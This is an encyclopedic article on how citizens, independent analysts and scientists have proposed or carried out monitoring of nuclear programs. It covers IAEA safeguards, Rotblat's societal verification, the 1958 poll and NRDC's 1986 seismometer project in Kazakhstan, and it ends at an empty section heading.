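# Citizens and independent analysts as monitors of nuclear programs

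## Who checks nuclear agreements, and what outsiders can add

In independent monitoring of nuclear programs, people outside government check whether states keep their promises about nuclear weapons. Official monitoring has two main parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body in Vienna, sends inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, and the larger powers watch one another with satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors. Outsiders have no right to enter plants and no spy satellites, so they work from personal knowledge or from material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, state media and company records.

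Since 1946, scientists have proposed that ordinary citizens help check nuclear agreements, chiefly by reporting on their own governments. Nothing on that scale ever came about, but a small community of research institutes, bloggers and amateurs did develop. They mostly study foreign countries from a distance and publish what they find. How much they can contribute depends on what a state must build before it has a bomb, and on how much of that official inspectors are allowed to examine.

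### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms in a very fast chain reaction. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state can't mine either one in usable form, so it has to manufacture the material. This is usually the largest and most expensive part of a weapons program.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that can sustain one. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers generally want about 90 percent. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and feeds it into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the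 middle. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. A sizable program runs thousands of machines. The rotors need unusually strong metal or carbon fibre, and the plant needs vacuum pumps and power supplies that few companies make.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays over several days. Operators remove the used fuel, which is too radioactive to work near without heavy shielding, and let it cool. A reprocessing plant then chops it up, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, using remote-controlled machinery behind thick concrete. A running reactor gives off heat that has to go into a river, the sea or a cooling tower. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide because it draws modest amounts of electricity, gives off little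 heat and can fit inside a tunnel or a building that looks like a warehouse.

The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate quantity from which a state could make one bomb. But states seldom want only one. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) estimate that even a simple arsenal would require tens to hundreds of kilograms, and they argue that production on this scale takes longer and is more complex, which raises the risk of early detection. It also requires many people, from chemists and welders to drivers and guards, any of whom might disclose it.

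Satellite images show little of the work of designing a nuclear weapon. When the IAEA examined Iran's past work, the activities it judged relevant to an explosive device included computer modelling, detonator development and experiments on how materials behave under explosive shock. A fairly small team can do much of this in ordinary laboratories.

### What the treaty requires and what inspectors check

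Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for weapons, and every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel produces some plutonium. A ban on bombs therefore requires monitoring civilian plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, provides the legal basis. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises under Article II "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article III requires these members to conclude agreements with the IAEA so that the agency can verify the promise.

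Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and analysis that the IAEA does under these agreements. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. As in an audit, inspectors then compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports. They also measure the material, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras so they can tell if anyone moves material between visits. They visit during construction, after maintenance and at closure to check the plant's design against what the state declared. *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a Xinhua article, reports the IAEA's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals. The agency also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, a kind of image that independent analysts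 buy too.

In routine inspections, the type the IAEA uses most, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection under defined procedures.

Coverage is also uneven across countries. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, though according to the Arms Control Association all five have signed voluntary agreements that let the IAEA into selected civilian facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA says their safeguards cover only the material and facilities specified in their agreements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Inspectors therefore do the least in the nine states that have nuclear weapons, and information about those arsenals has to come from other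 sources.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

A state's declaration is correct if the listed material exists in the stated place and amount, and complete if the list leaves nothing out. Accountancy tests correctness well but is poor at testing completeness, because a government can keep accurate records for the plants that inspectors visit while running a secret plant on uranium it never reported. A nuclear site that a state had to report to the IAEA but did not is called an undeclared facility.

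In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a secret nuclear weapons program despite having a safeguards agreement. Until then, safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The discovery led to an effort to give the International Atomic Energy Agency more access to information and places. In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees its work, approved the Model Additional Protocol. Laura Rockwood, the protocol's principal author, also co-wrote the Vienna paper.

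The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state may sign on top of its basic one. It extends reporting to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there for other work. They can also take environmental samples away from declared locations, where particles of uranium or plutonium may reveal unreported work. Sampling across a wide area needs the Board's approval and consultation with the state.

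All this gives inspectors a better chance of finding an undeclared facility, but they still need a reason to look in one place rather than another. Confirming that a country has declared everything also takes a long time, even when its government cooperates. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, revealed the program in 1993 and invited the IAEA to inspect more or less anywhere. As Mian and colleagues recount, the agency could not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

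The IAEA reports the two kinds of assurance separately each year. The 2025 results appear in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. Of 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, the same number as in 2024. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The conclusion was also limited to declared material for 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. Many of the states without the fuller conclusion have almost no nuclear industry, so the results do not imply that dozens of countries are hiding something. They do show that ruling out a hidden program is much harder than counting a known stockpile.

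A safeguards case can stay open for decades. In May 2025 the IAEA's Director General reported to the Board that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad (*GOV/2025/25, NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency assessed that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured program that ran until the early 2000s.

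### National technical means

Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance with their arms control treaties, which dealt with missiles, bombers and tests. They used what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors. These suited governments that would not let each other's inspectors in. In the talks that led to the test ban of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could verify from afar.

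The two arms agreements of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, also relied on national technical means alone. In most such treaties, each party promised not to obstruct the other's sensors, for instance by deliberately concealing missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty introduced on-site inspection, which later treaties combined with satellites and data exchanges. Mayhew and colleagues observe that the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired by April 2026 without a replacement.

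States have practical reasons to guard what these sensors reveal. Officials in a photographed country can learn from a sharp image how much detail the camera can resolve, and the image's date and angle help them work out when the satellite passes overhead. They can then put a roof over the work or schedule it between passes. Intercepted messages are even more sensitive, because publishing one may reveal which channel the eavesdroppers had reached. So a government may be quite sure that another state is cheating and still not make its evidence public.

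Because of that secrecy, anyone without their own satellites must take the accusation on trust or ignore it. The accusing government may be mistaken, or may have its own reasons for making the charge. Mayhew and colleagues note that the IAEA uses national technical means relatively rarely in safeguards, because intelligence of this kind needs corroboration. When anyone can buy a picture, other people can check what location it shows, argue over the shadows and order a second image from another company.

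### The citizen, the analyst and the inspector

People often use "outside monitoring" for several very different jobs. The original proposal was citizen reporting, in which people tell an international body about violations by their own state. It is the best-known form of what the physicist Joseph Rotblat called societal verification. Most outside monitoring today is open-source analysis, in which independent analysts study foreign states using lawfully available material. Both jobs differ from that of an inspector, who enters a plant because its government signed an agreement to allow it.

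Some citizens have the advantage of working inside a nuclear program. A technician who machines a part or runs a calculation may know what it is for, and Mian and colleagues think such people would matter most in exposing weapons research, the part of a program that is hardest to see from above. But citizens who report on their own government risk punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician in Israel's nuclear program, revealed details of it in 1986 and went to prison for 18 years. Mian and colleagues call the history of individuals exposing nuclear weapons activities "limited", and such penalties help explain why.

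Independent analysts usually run much less risk and know much less. Some work at research institutes and others are hobbyists. No treaty limits which countries they may examine, so they can study Israel or the United States as readily as Iran, and they can publish without a government's permission. But they cannot make anyone answer questions. A photograph may show a new building, a fence and a line of lorries, and still leave three or four plausible explanations for what goes on inside.

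Inspectors can often settle such questions because they can enter a site, take samples and ask for records. But they can't always get the access an agreement grants them. Rafael Grossi, Director General of the IAEA, told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran that February because of the military conflict. It had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and none at Iran's other declared facilities.

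The IAEA turned to commercial satellite images while its inspectors were shut out of the sites. Newsday reported early in 2026 that the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, and activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow. The agency said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity at those two sites without access. Its staff were in much the same position as independent analysts, except that they could compare the images with years of inspection records that no outsider has.

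*Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Caughley's survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides verification into monitoring what states do, analysing evidence that may point to a violation, and determining whether a violation has occurred. Outsiders can do the monitoring and analysis, sometimes very well, but they cannot make a determination that binds a government. At the IAEA, that authority rests with the Board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

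Even without that authority, outsiders may affect what a government is willing to try. Caughley quotes the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw deterring cheating as the main role of verification in any arms control treaty. A government considering a secret plant has to think about everyone who might notice it. Inspectors have a known mandate, and the government may have some idea of what foreign satellites can see. It has less control over an outsider who subscribes to satellite images, and even less over an employee who objects to the plant and has somewhere safe to report it.

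## The proposal that citizens report violations, 1946 to 2017

In March 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard was already thinking about how to protect employees who reported violations. He was working on the American bomb project, and he drafted a memorandum for President Roosevelt on how countries might control nuclear weapons after the war. He took a warning from Germany after the First World War, where many Germans had been willing to tell the Allied control commission about breaches of the disarmament terms. German courts tried those who did so under the espionage law, which the Treaty of Versailles had not required Germany to repeal, and gave them heavy sentences. Szilard wanted inspectors to be able to ask physicists and engineers everywhere for information, but he thought this would be possible only if somebody could guarantee the safety of their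 families.

Leo Szilard developed his ideas on inspection in a 1946 essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" A Princeton University workshop report, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), identifies this essay as the origin of the proposal that civil society help monitor nuclear treaties. Over the next fifteen years, other scholars worked out what a treaty with such monitoring would have to contain.

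### Rewards, asylum and test letters

Most of the detailed proposals date from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when governments were debating a nuclear test ban and "general and complete disarmament", the abolition of nearly all national armed forces. Bansak (2012), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that specialists expected physical inspection to leave gaps, because inspectors could not go everywhere and their instruments could not detect everything. Some proposed looking for knowledge of violations as well as physical evidence. A government can hide a bomb in a cave, but the people who built and moved it still know about it. Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on the subject at the RAND Corporation in 1956, was among those who called this approach "non-physical inspection" or "knowledge detection".

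Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, quotes the provision that Bohn wanted in any arms agreement. Every government would have to pass laws making it a crime to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the international agency. It would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Inspectors might need years to find a hidden bomb, but they could see within weeks whether a government had told its people about their duty to report.

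Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, put similar rules into *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised UN Charter. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would set rules for rewarding informants and for giving asylum to them and their families, and no nation could penalise them. These clauses addressed the gap that Szilard had found in the Treaty of Versailles, although asylum would do little for an informant who could not get their family out of the country.

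In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a work of fiction from 1961, Szilard proposed a tax-free award of one million dollars for reporting a violation. The accused government would pay it, and would get the money back if the information proved invalid. The money would have let a family start again abroad, but the scheme relied on a government caught cheating to pay the person who had exposed it. He did not expect any arrangement to be perfect. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conferences of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, Szilard (1961) argued that inspection looked nearly impossible only because people wanted a foolproof treaty with every measure spelled out in advance.

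The most practical plan came from Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), he estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a large country, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour. A secret program on that scale would have to stay hidden at many points, and inspectors would need to discover only a few of them. Melman proposed that citizens everywhere have a duty to report violations, and called this "inspection by the people".

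Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of reporting, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is only half of one percent, the chance of at least one report among 1,000 workers is still above 99 percent. Real workers are not independent in this way, since a security service can choose them for their loyalty, watch them and tell most of them little about what they are making. But a government that needs thousands of workers still needs every one of them to keep quiet.

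Melman also proposed that the inspectors have guaranteed time on radio and television to explain what people should look for, such as parts made to unusually fine tolerances, or university workshops turning out military components. Citizens could then write to the inspectors at a public address in the capital. To check whether the government was intercepting this mail, the inspectors would constantly post test letters from all over the country and investigate if any went missing or showed signs of tampering. He suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design suitable envelopes.

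### The poll of 1958

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, tested public support for the idea as part of the same study. In March 1958 George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* did so in Japan. The interviewers asked three main questions:

1. Would you favour or oppose a worldwide organisation that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation makes atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and missiles?
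2. If this organisation existed, would you favour or oppose making it each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them?
3. If you knew that someone in this country was secretly attempting to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's office here?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,602 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
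| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

In the United States, support rose from one question to the next, although Evan had expected it to fall because each question asked more of the respondent. Americans who opposed the inspection body often said that nobody could trust the Russians. Those willing to report tended to say that people should obey the law, though no such law existed.

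Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of other respondents. Rotblat later relied on this difference to single out scientists and engineers as the key group. But there were only 51 of them, and 3,578 other respondents, so even in a simple random sample the 84 percent figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. Evan also pooled the 51 across countries. Americans made up 44 percent of all respondents and were unusually willing to report, so if most of the 51 were American, nationality could explain much of the gap.

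A more serious difficulty is that the third question referred to "someone" making forbidden weapons, which respondents could have taken to mean a criminal gang or a foreign agent. It did not mention reporting one's own government or employer, breaking an oath of secrecy, or risking prison. Governments also select insiders partly for their willingness to keep secrets, so a national sample cannot show how insiders would behave when they might lose their careers or their freedom for reporting.

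Evan thought respondents' opinions were probably not strong enough to predict their actions with confidence, because the idea was new to most of them and the situation was hypothetical. But he expected an actual law to make reporting more acceptable. Melman argued that even half the stated level of support would be a massive obstacle to a secret program. That is reasonable for the six countries in the poll, but none of them was communist, and Melman doubted that a poll in the Soviet Union could support similar conclusions. He wrote that unless conditions there changed, inspectors would have to do almost all the work themselves.

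Interest in the proposal faded later in the 1960s, which Bansak attributes to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites. The Princeton workshop report adds that American fears about spying were also an obstacle. Satellites suited governments, which could use them to watch a rival's missile bases without giving their own citizens any new right to disclose secrets.

### Rotblat's case for zero

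Joseph Rotblat revived the proposal after the Soviet Union collapsed. He had left the American bomb project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no viable program, and he later helped found Pugwash. In 1992 he introduced the term "societal verification", which he defined as monitoring treaty compliance by means other than technology and involving the whole community or large parts of it. His 1993 chapter contains the fullest version of the argument.

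Rotblat thought that inspectors and instruments could already verify cuts down to a few percent of existing arsenals. Hiding ten extra warheads gains a country little when it and another country each keep several hundred, but in a world with no other nuclear weapons, those ten would give it great power to threaten everyone else. He wrote that governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 percent effective for other kinds of weapon. A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need an error rate very close to zero, and he did not expect technical methods alone to achieve that.

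Rotblat thought citizens could fill the gap because a nuclear program needs many specialists and complex facilities. A government that cheated would run a considerable risk that one of its own people would report it before it had gained anything. He also expected people to feel more strongly about nuclear weapons than about other arms, since they associated nuclear war with the end of civilisation.

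This reasoning applies better to making new weapons than to hiding old ones. Melman had asked three "evasion teams" of technically trained people from outside government to plan how to cheat on a disarmament agreement. They found secret production very difficult. One team thought the best chance lay in concealing weapons while disarmament was still being phased in, and Melman agreed. The same team described a weapon system that as few as six men could operate. If each had the half-percent chance of reporting used above, the chance that at least one would report it would be only about 3 percent.

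Melman answered that six men could not fight a military campaign without help from part of the population. But Rotblat was worried about blackmail, which requires only a few working bombs and a government prepared to threaten their use. Warheads do need maintenance, so a hidden stockpile would involve more people as the years passed. Rotblat's case for citizen reporting depended on getting the chance of missing such a stockpile close to zero, but he did not estimate how much reporting would reduce it.

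Rotblat proposed making reporting "the right and the civic duty of the citizen" by law. A clause in the disarmament treaty would require each country to write this into its own law, so that telling an international authority about a violation would no longer be treason. Rotblat expected governments to complain that this infringed their sovereignty. He replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and cited Britain's acceptance that European Community law took precedence over its own. He suggested putting such a clause into every new treaty to find out whether states would agree to it.

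In Rotblat's scheme, ordinary citizens would report whatever they happened to learn, while scientists and engineers would watch their own professions more systematically. He wanted scientists to set up watchdog organisations that would keep a register of people with relevant skills and note when any of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. The organisations would also look for unexplained projects at universities, unusually heavy recruitment of young engineers and large purchases of certain equipment. He expected this monitoring to become easier once countries had closed or converted weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California, because secret research would then no longer be normal.

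He said that scientists could do this "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues". That is hard to accept, since the register would follow named people from job to job and treat a gap in their publications as a possible clue. But the register has the advantage of not depending on a conspirator's change of heart. A colleague outside the project could notice that several specialists had stopped publishing at the same time and ask where they had gone.

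### Dictatorships, hoaxes and loyalty

Rotblat addressed the objection that citizen reporting would fail under a dictatorship, using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. If nearly every other country had signed the disarmament treaty, he argued, Iraq could refuse to join, but others would take the refusal as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where Iraqis could report what they knew. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

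An office in Baghdad would have given informants somewhere to go, but the police could still have photographed everyone who went in and arrested informants' relatives afterwards. Iraq had already joined the NPT and cheated on it, so the prospect of being treated as an outlaw had not deterred its government. Rotblat's proposal would put a dictator in a harder position, but citizens would be about as afraid to report violations as before.

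A government planning to cheat could also flood the system with false reports of violations until nobody trusted it. Rotblat compared this to bomb hoaxes on aircraft, which societies had learned to manage. He suggested that the authority investigate whether informants were acting in good faith, punish deliberate lies and disregard anonymous reports. Disregarding anonymous reports would protect the authority from hoaxes but make reporting harder for people in dictatorships, who have the strongest reasons to hide their names. Rotblat acknowledged that the procedure for checking reports needed more study.

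Clark, Sohn, Szilard and Bohn had all favoured rewards for informants, but Rotblat was doubtful. He thought that people should report out of a sense of moral obligation, and he feared that payment might encourage false reports. He accepted that money could help in some cases, since an informant who loses a job and has to leave the country needs it whatever the motive for reporting. He would have routinely paid only informants' expenses.

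Rotblat regarded the apparent disloyalty of reporting on one's own country as one of the hardest problems with the proposal. Children learn not to tell on their brothers and sisters, and nations punish people who reveal secrets. He observed that people already have several loyalties, to family, profession and country, and that loyalties to larger groups take precedence because larger groups offer more security. Nuclear weapons threatened everyone, so he wanted people to develop a further loyalty to mankind. He expected scientists to lead because they shared methods and ethics across borders.

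Ken Alibek's career suggests how slowly that might happen. When he joined the main Soviet agency for biological weapons research in 1975, his superiors told him that the work violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed. They also told him that the United States had a secret program of its own. He had no legal duty to report the violation, which Rotblat's clause would have given him, but he knew about it from the start. His belief that the other side was cheating too was enough for him to set it aside and go ahead without much difficulty. He revealed the details only after leaving the country.

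### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu, the Israeli technician, did disclose what he knew. He worked at the secret Dimona nuclear complex from 1976 to 1985 and photographed the areas he could enter, along with models of bomb components. He gave the photographs and his notes to the *Sunday Times* of London, which published the story on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him and taken him to Israel. A court tried him in secret for breaking his oath of secrecy, and he spent 18 years in prison, about ten of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government refused to let him leave the country.

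According to Mian and colleagues, Vanunu said at his trial that he had acted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons program and open it to inspection. Rotblat defended him as a man who had followed his conscience, but most Israelis regarded him as a traitor. He revealed far more detail than a satellite could have photographed, but Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

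A treaty protecting citizens who report violations would not automatically have covered Vanunu. Such protection applies only to violations of agreements that a state has accepted, and Israel never joined the NPT, so its arsenal did not violate that treaty. He also went to a newspaper, whereas Rotblat wanted citizens to report to an international authority. Vanunu's punishment is strong evidence of what an insider risks without legal protection, but much weaker evidence of how many people would come forward if the law protected them. No country with a nuclear weapons program has tried such protection.

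### From informants to sensors

In June 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, took up Rotblat's idea in a lecture named after him at the Hay Festival in Wales. In *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Gottemoeller (2012) agreed with Rotblat that cheating matters more as arsenals approach zero, and argued that phones and social networks had brought societal verification closer to reality.

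One of Gottemoeller's examples was a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes by rewarding people both for spotting balloons and for recruiting others to look. But the organisers had placed the balloons where people could see them, while a government hiding missiles would keep them out of sight. Gottemoeller wondered whether public searches would work for caves and deep underground facilities.

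She also proposed using the small motion sensors in tablets to detect underground nuclear tests. A single tablet may shake because someone bumped the table, but if thousands shake at almost the same moment, a central computer can use their locations and the exact times to work out where the disturbance began. Specialists would need other instruments to tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

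In Gottemoeller's "public verification challenge", a government would invite its own citizens to help prove that it was keeping an agreement. Participants would be helping their government rather than exposing it, which largely avoids Rotblat's problem of disloyalty. But a government that is cheating has little reason to issue an honest challenge, and Gottemoeller warned that states might manipulate the exercise or extract data from citizens without their knowledge. Citizens' phones also cannot replace a technician's knowledge of what a particular component is for. Gottemoeller wanted these methods to supplement existing verification.

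By this time non-governmental organisations were already using commercial satellite images to study foreign nuclear programs. Bansak valued their work but wanted much wider public participation. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, is more critical, arguing that some prominent efforts depart from the spirit of the original idea and have let states use them to serve American and Western interests. Rotblat had wanted people to watch their own governments as part of disarmament by every nuclear power.

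### The Rotblat clause

Supporters of abolition kept citizen reporting in their plans. According to Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers*, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, would protect people who reported suspected violations and give them a right of asylum. In 2016 a UN working group on disarmament included citizen reporting among possible verification measures. That December, the General Assembly called for negotiations on a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, and the negotiations began in March 2017.

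In June 2017, Mian and colleagues urged the negotiators to put Rotblat's proposal into law through what they called a "Rotblat clause", under which states would pass laws requiring all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did.

The negotiators did not agree to the clause. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted that July, instead requires its members to designate a "competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons programs (Patton, Philippe and Mian, *Fit for Purpose*, 2019). That leaves much of the detail for later, and a future agreement could still include a duty to report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, whose scientists and technicians would have the most to disclose, took part in the negotiations.

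## Private scientists measure and publish, 1945 to 1989

The plans for citizen reporting were never carried out, but over the same decades a few American scientists outside government began to collect nuclear information themselves. They counted warheads using public documents. In the late 1980s they also went to the Soviet Union, where they set up seismometers near a nuclear test site and measured the radiation from a live warhead aboard a cruiser.

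### From the Manhattan Project to the warhead count

In the autumn of 1945, scientists who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, Chicago, Oak Ridge and elsewhere formed local associations to argue for the control of atomic energy. The associations soon united as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which within months became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It first campaigned against a bill that would have given the army a large role in controlling atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. But the Act made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, which left independent scientists with little public information to work with.

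The FAS mostly lobbied and advised, though it later helped bring satellite images to the public. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), founded in 1970 to fight environmental cases in court, took up counting warheads. Its nuclear work began with civilian reactors. Thomas Cochran, a physicist who joined in 1973, opposed the government's plan for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume and would have made it an ordinary commercial fuel. The federal agency that developed these reactors also made the country's warheads. In an interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* (1995), Cochran said that his program always kept a place for a lawyer, who watched for breaches of environmental law at nuclear facilities. Anyone suing the weapons plants had good reason to learn what they produced.

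In 1984 Cochran, William Arkin and Milton Hoenig published the first volume of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, on American forces. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, four more volumes followed by 1994: two on how and where the United States made warheads, one on Soviet weapons, and one on British, French and Chinese weapons.

The Databooks drew on unclassified material. The Energy Department and the Pentagon had to ask Congress for money every year, so they named weapon programs in their budget requests, and their officials testified about production and about which missiles and aircraft would carry the warheads. Researchers could also request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. A single document seldom gave the number of warheads of a particular type, but an analyst could calculate it if one hearing gave the number of missiles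 and another gave the number of warheads on each.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, applied the same kind of reasoning to bomb tests. The US government kept most yields secret but announced the depth of nearly every test in Nevada. The Databook listed the few published yields, and for those tests the depth in feet was usually about 450 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) By that rule, a bomb buried at 1,350 feet had a yield of about 27 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh warned that the rule could not give an accurate yield for every test, but it reproduced the overall pattern of American testing quite well.

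All this relied on American disclosure. The Soviet Union held no open hearings on its warhead budget, so anyone counting Soviet weapons depended largely on what Western governments chose to release.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended Soviet testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. For decades American officials had called verification the main obstacle to a complete ban.

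In 1983 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. The FAS answered the committee's public appeal and sent its leaders to Moscow that November. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had chaired the FAS, in October 1985 that the Soviet government would let a foreign group put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran was already advocating stations around the test sites of both countries.

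In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) says he formally proposed the project in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Velikhov had government approval six days later. He signed for the Academy, and chairman Adrian DeWind signed for NRDC. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project aimed to show that verification was not an obstacle to a test moratorium or ban.

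NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Some Politburo members strongly opposed letting Americans in before any Soviet team could go to Nevada, but the Americans moved quickly. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were running three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

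They started with portable surface instruments, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. For the second phase, Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where wind and traffic would disturb the seismometers less. The stations recorded American nuclear tests in Nevada, earthquakes, mine blasts and the background noise of the ground, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect.

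The stations did not record Soviet nuclear tests. In July 1986 Cochran told reporters that he expected Moscow to let the instruments run if testing resumed (Los Angeles Times, 1986). But when the Soviet moratorium ended in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted on switching the instruments off. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test, and the staff shut down and sealed the equipment. Getting the American team back afterwards took so long that the stations were off about half the time in the first months.

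Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the project was meant to show that seismologists could detect secret tests. Each shutdown also gave NRDC formal advance notice of a Soviet test, which no outsider had ever received. This is a fair defence for a complete ban. But the US government was then accusing the Soviet Union of testing bombs above an agreed size, and instruments that the Soviet government could switch off before every test were no use for checking that.

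In September 1987 the two teams set off conventional explosives to test the stations' sensitivity. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists two shots of 9 tons, less than a hundredth of a kiloton, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. A third shot, of 20 tons, reached only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground. Its weak signal shows that magnitude depends heavily on how an explosion transfers its energy to the rock. A government could exploit this by testing in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the signal. Cochran cited an estimate that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if tests were muffled this way. Early data from Kazakhstan agreed with the assumptions behind the estimate, but three stations around a known site could not test the proposed network.

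### Washington's response

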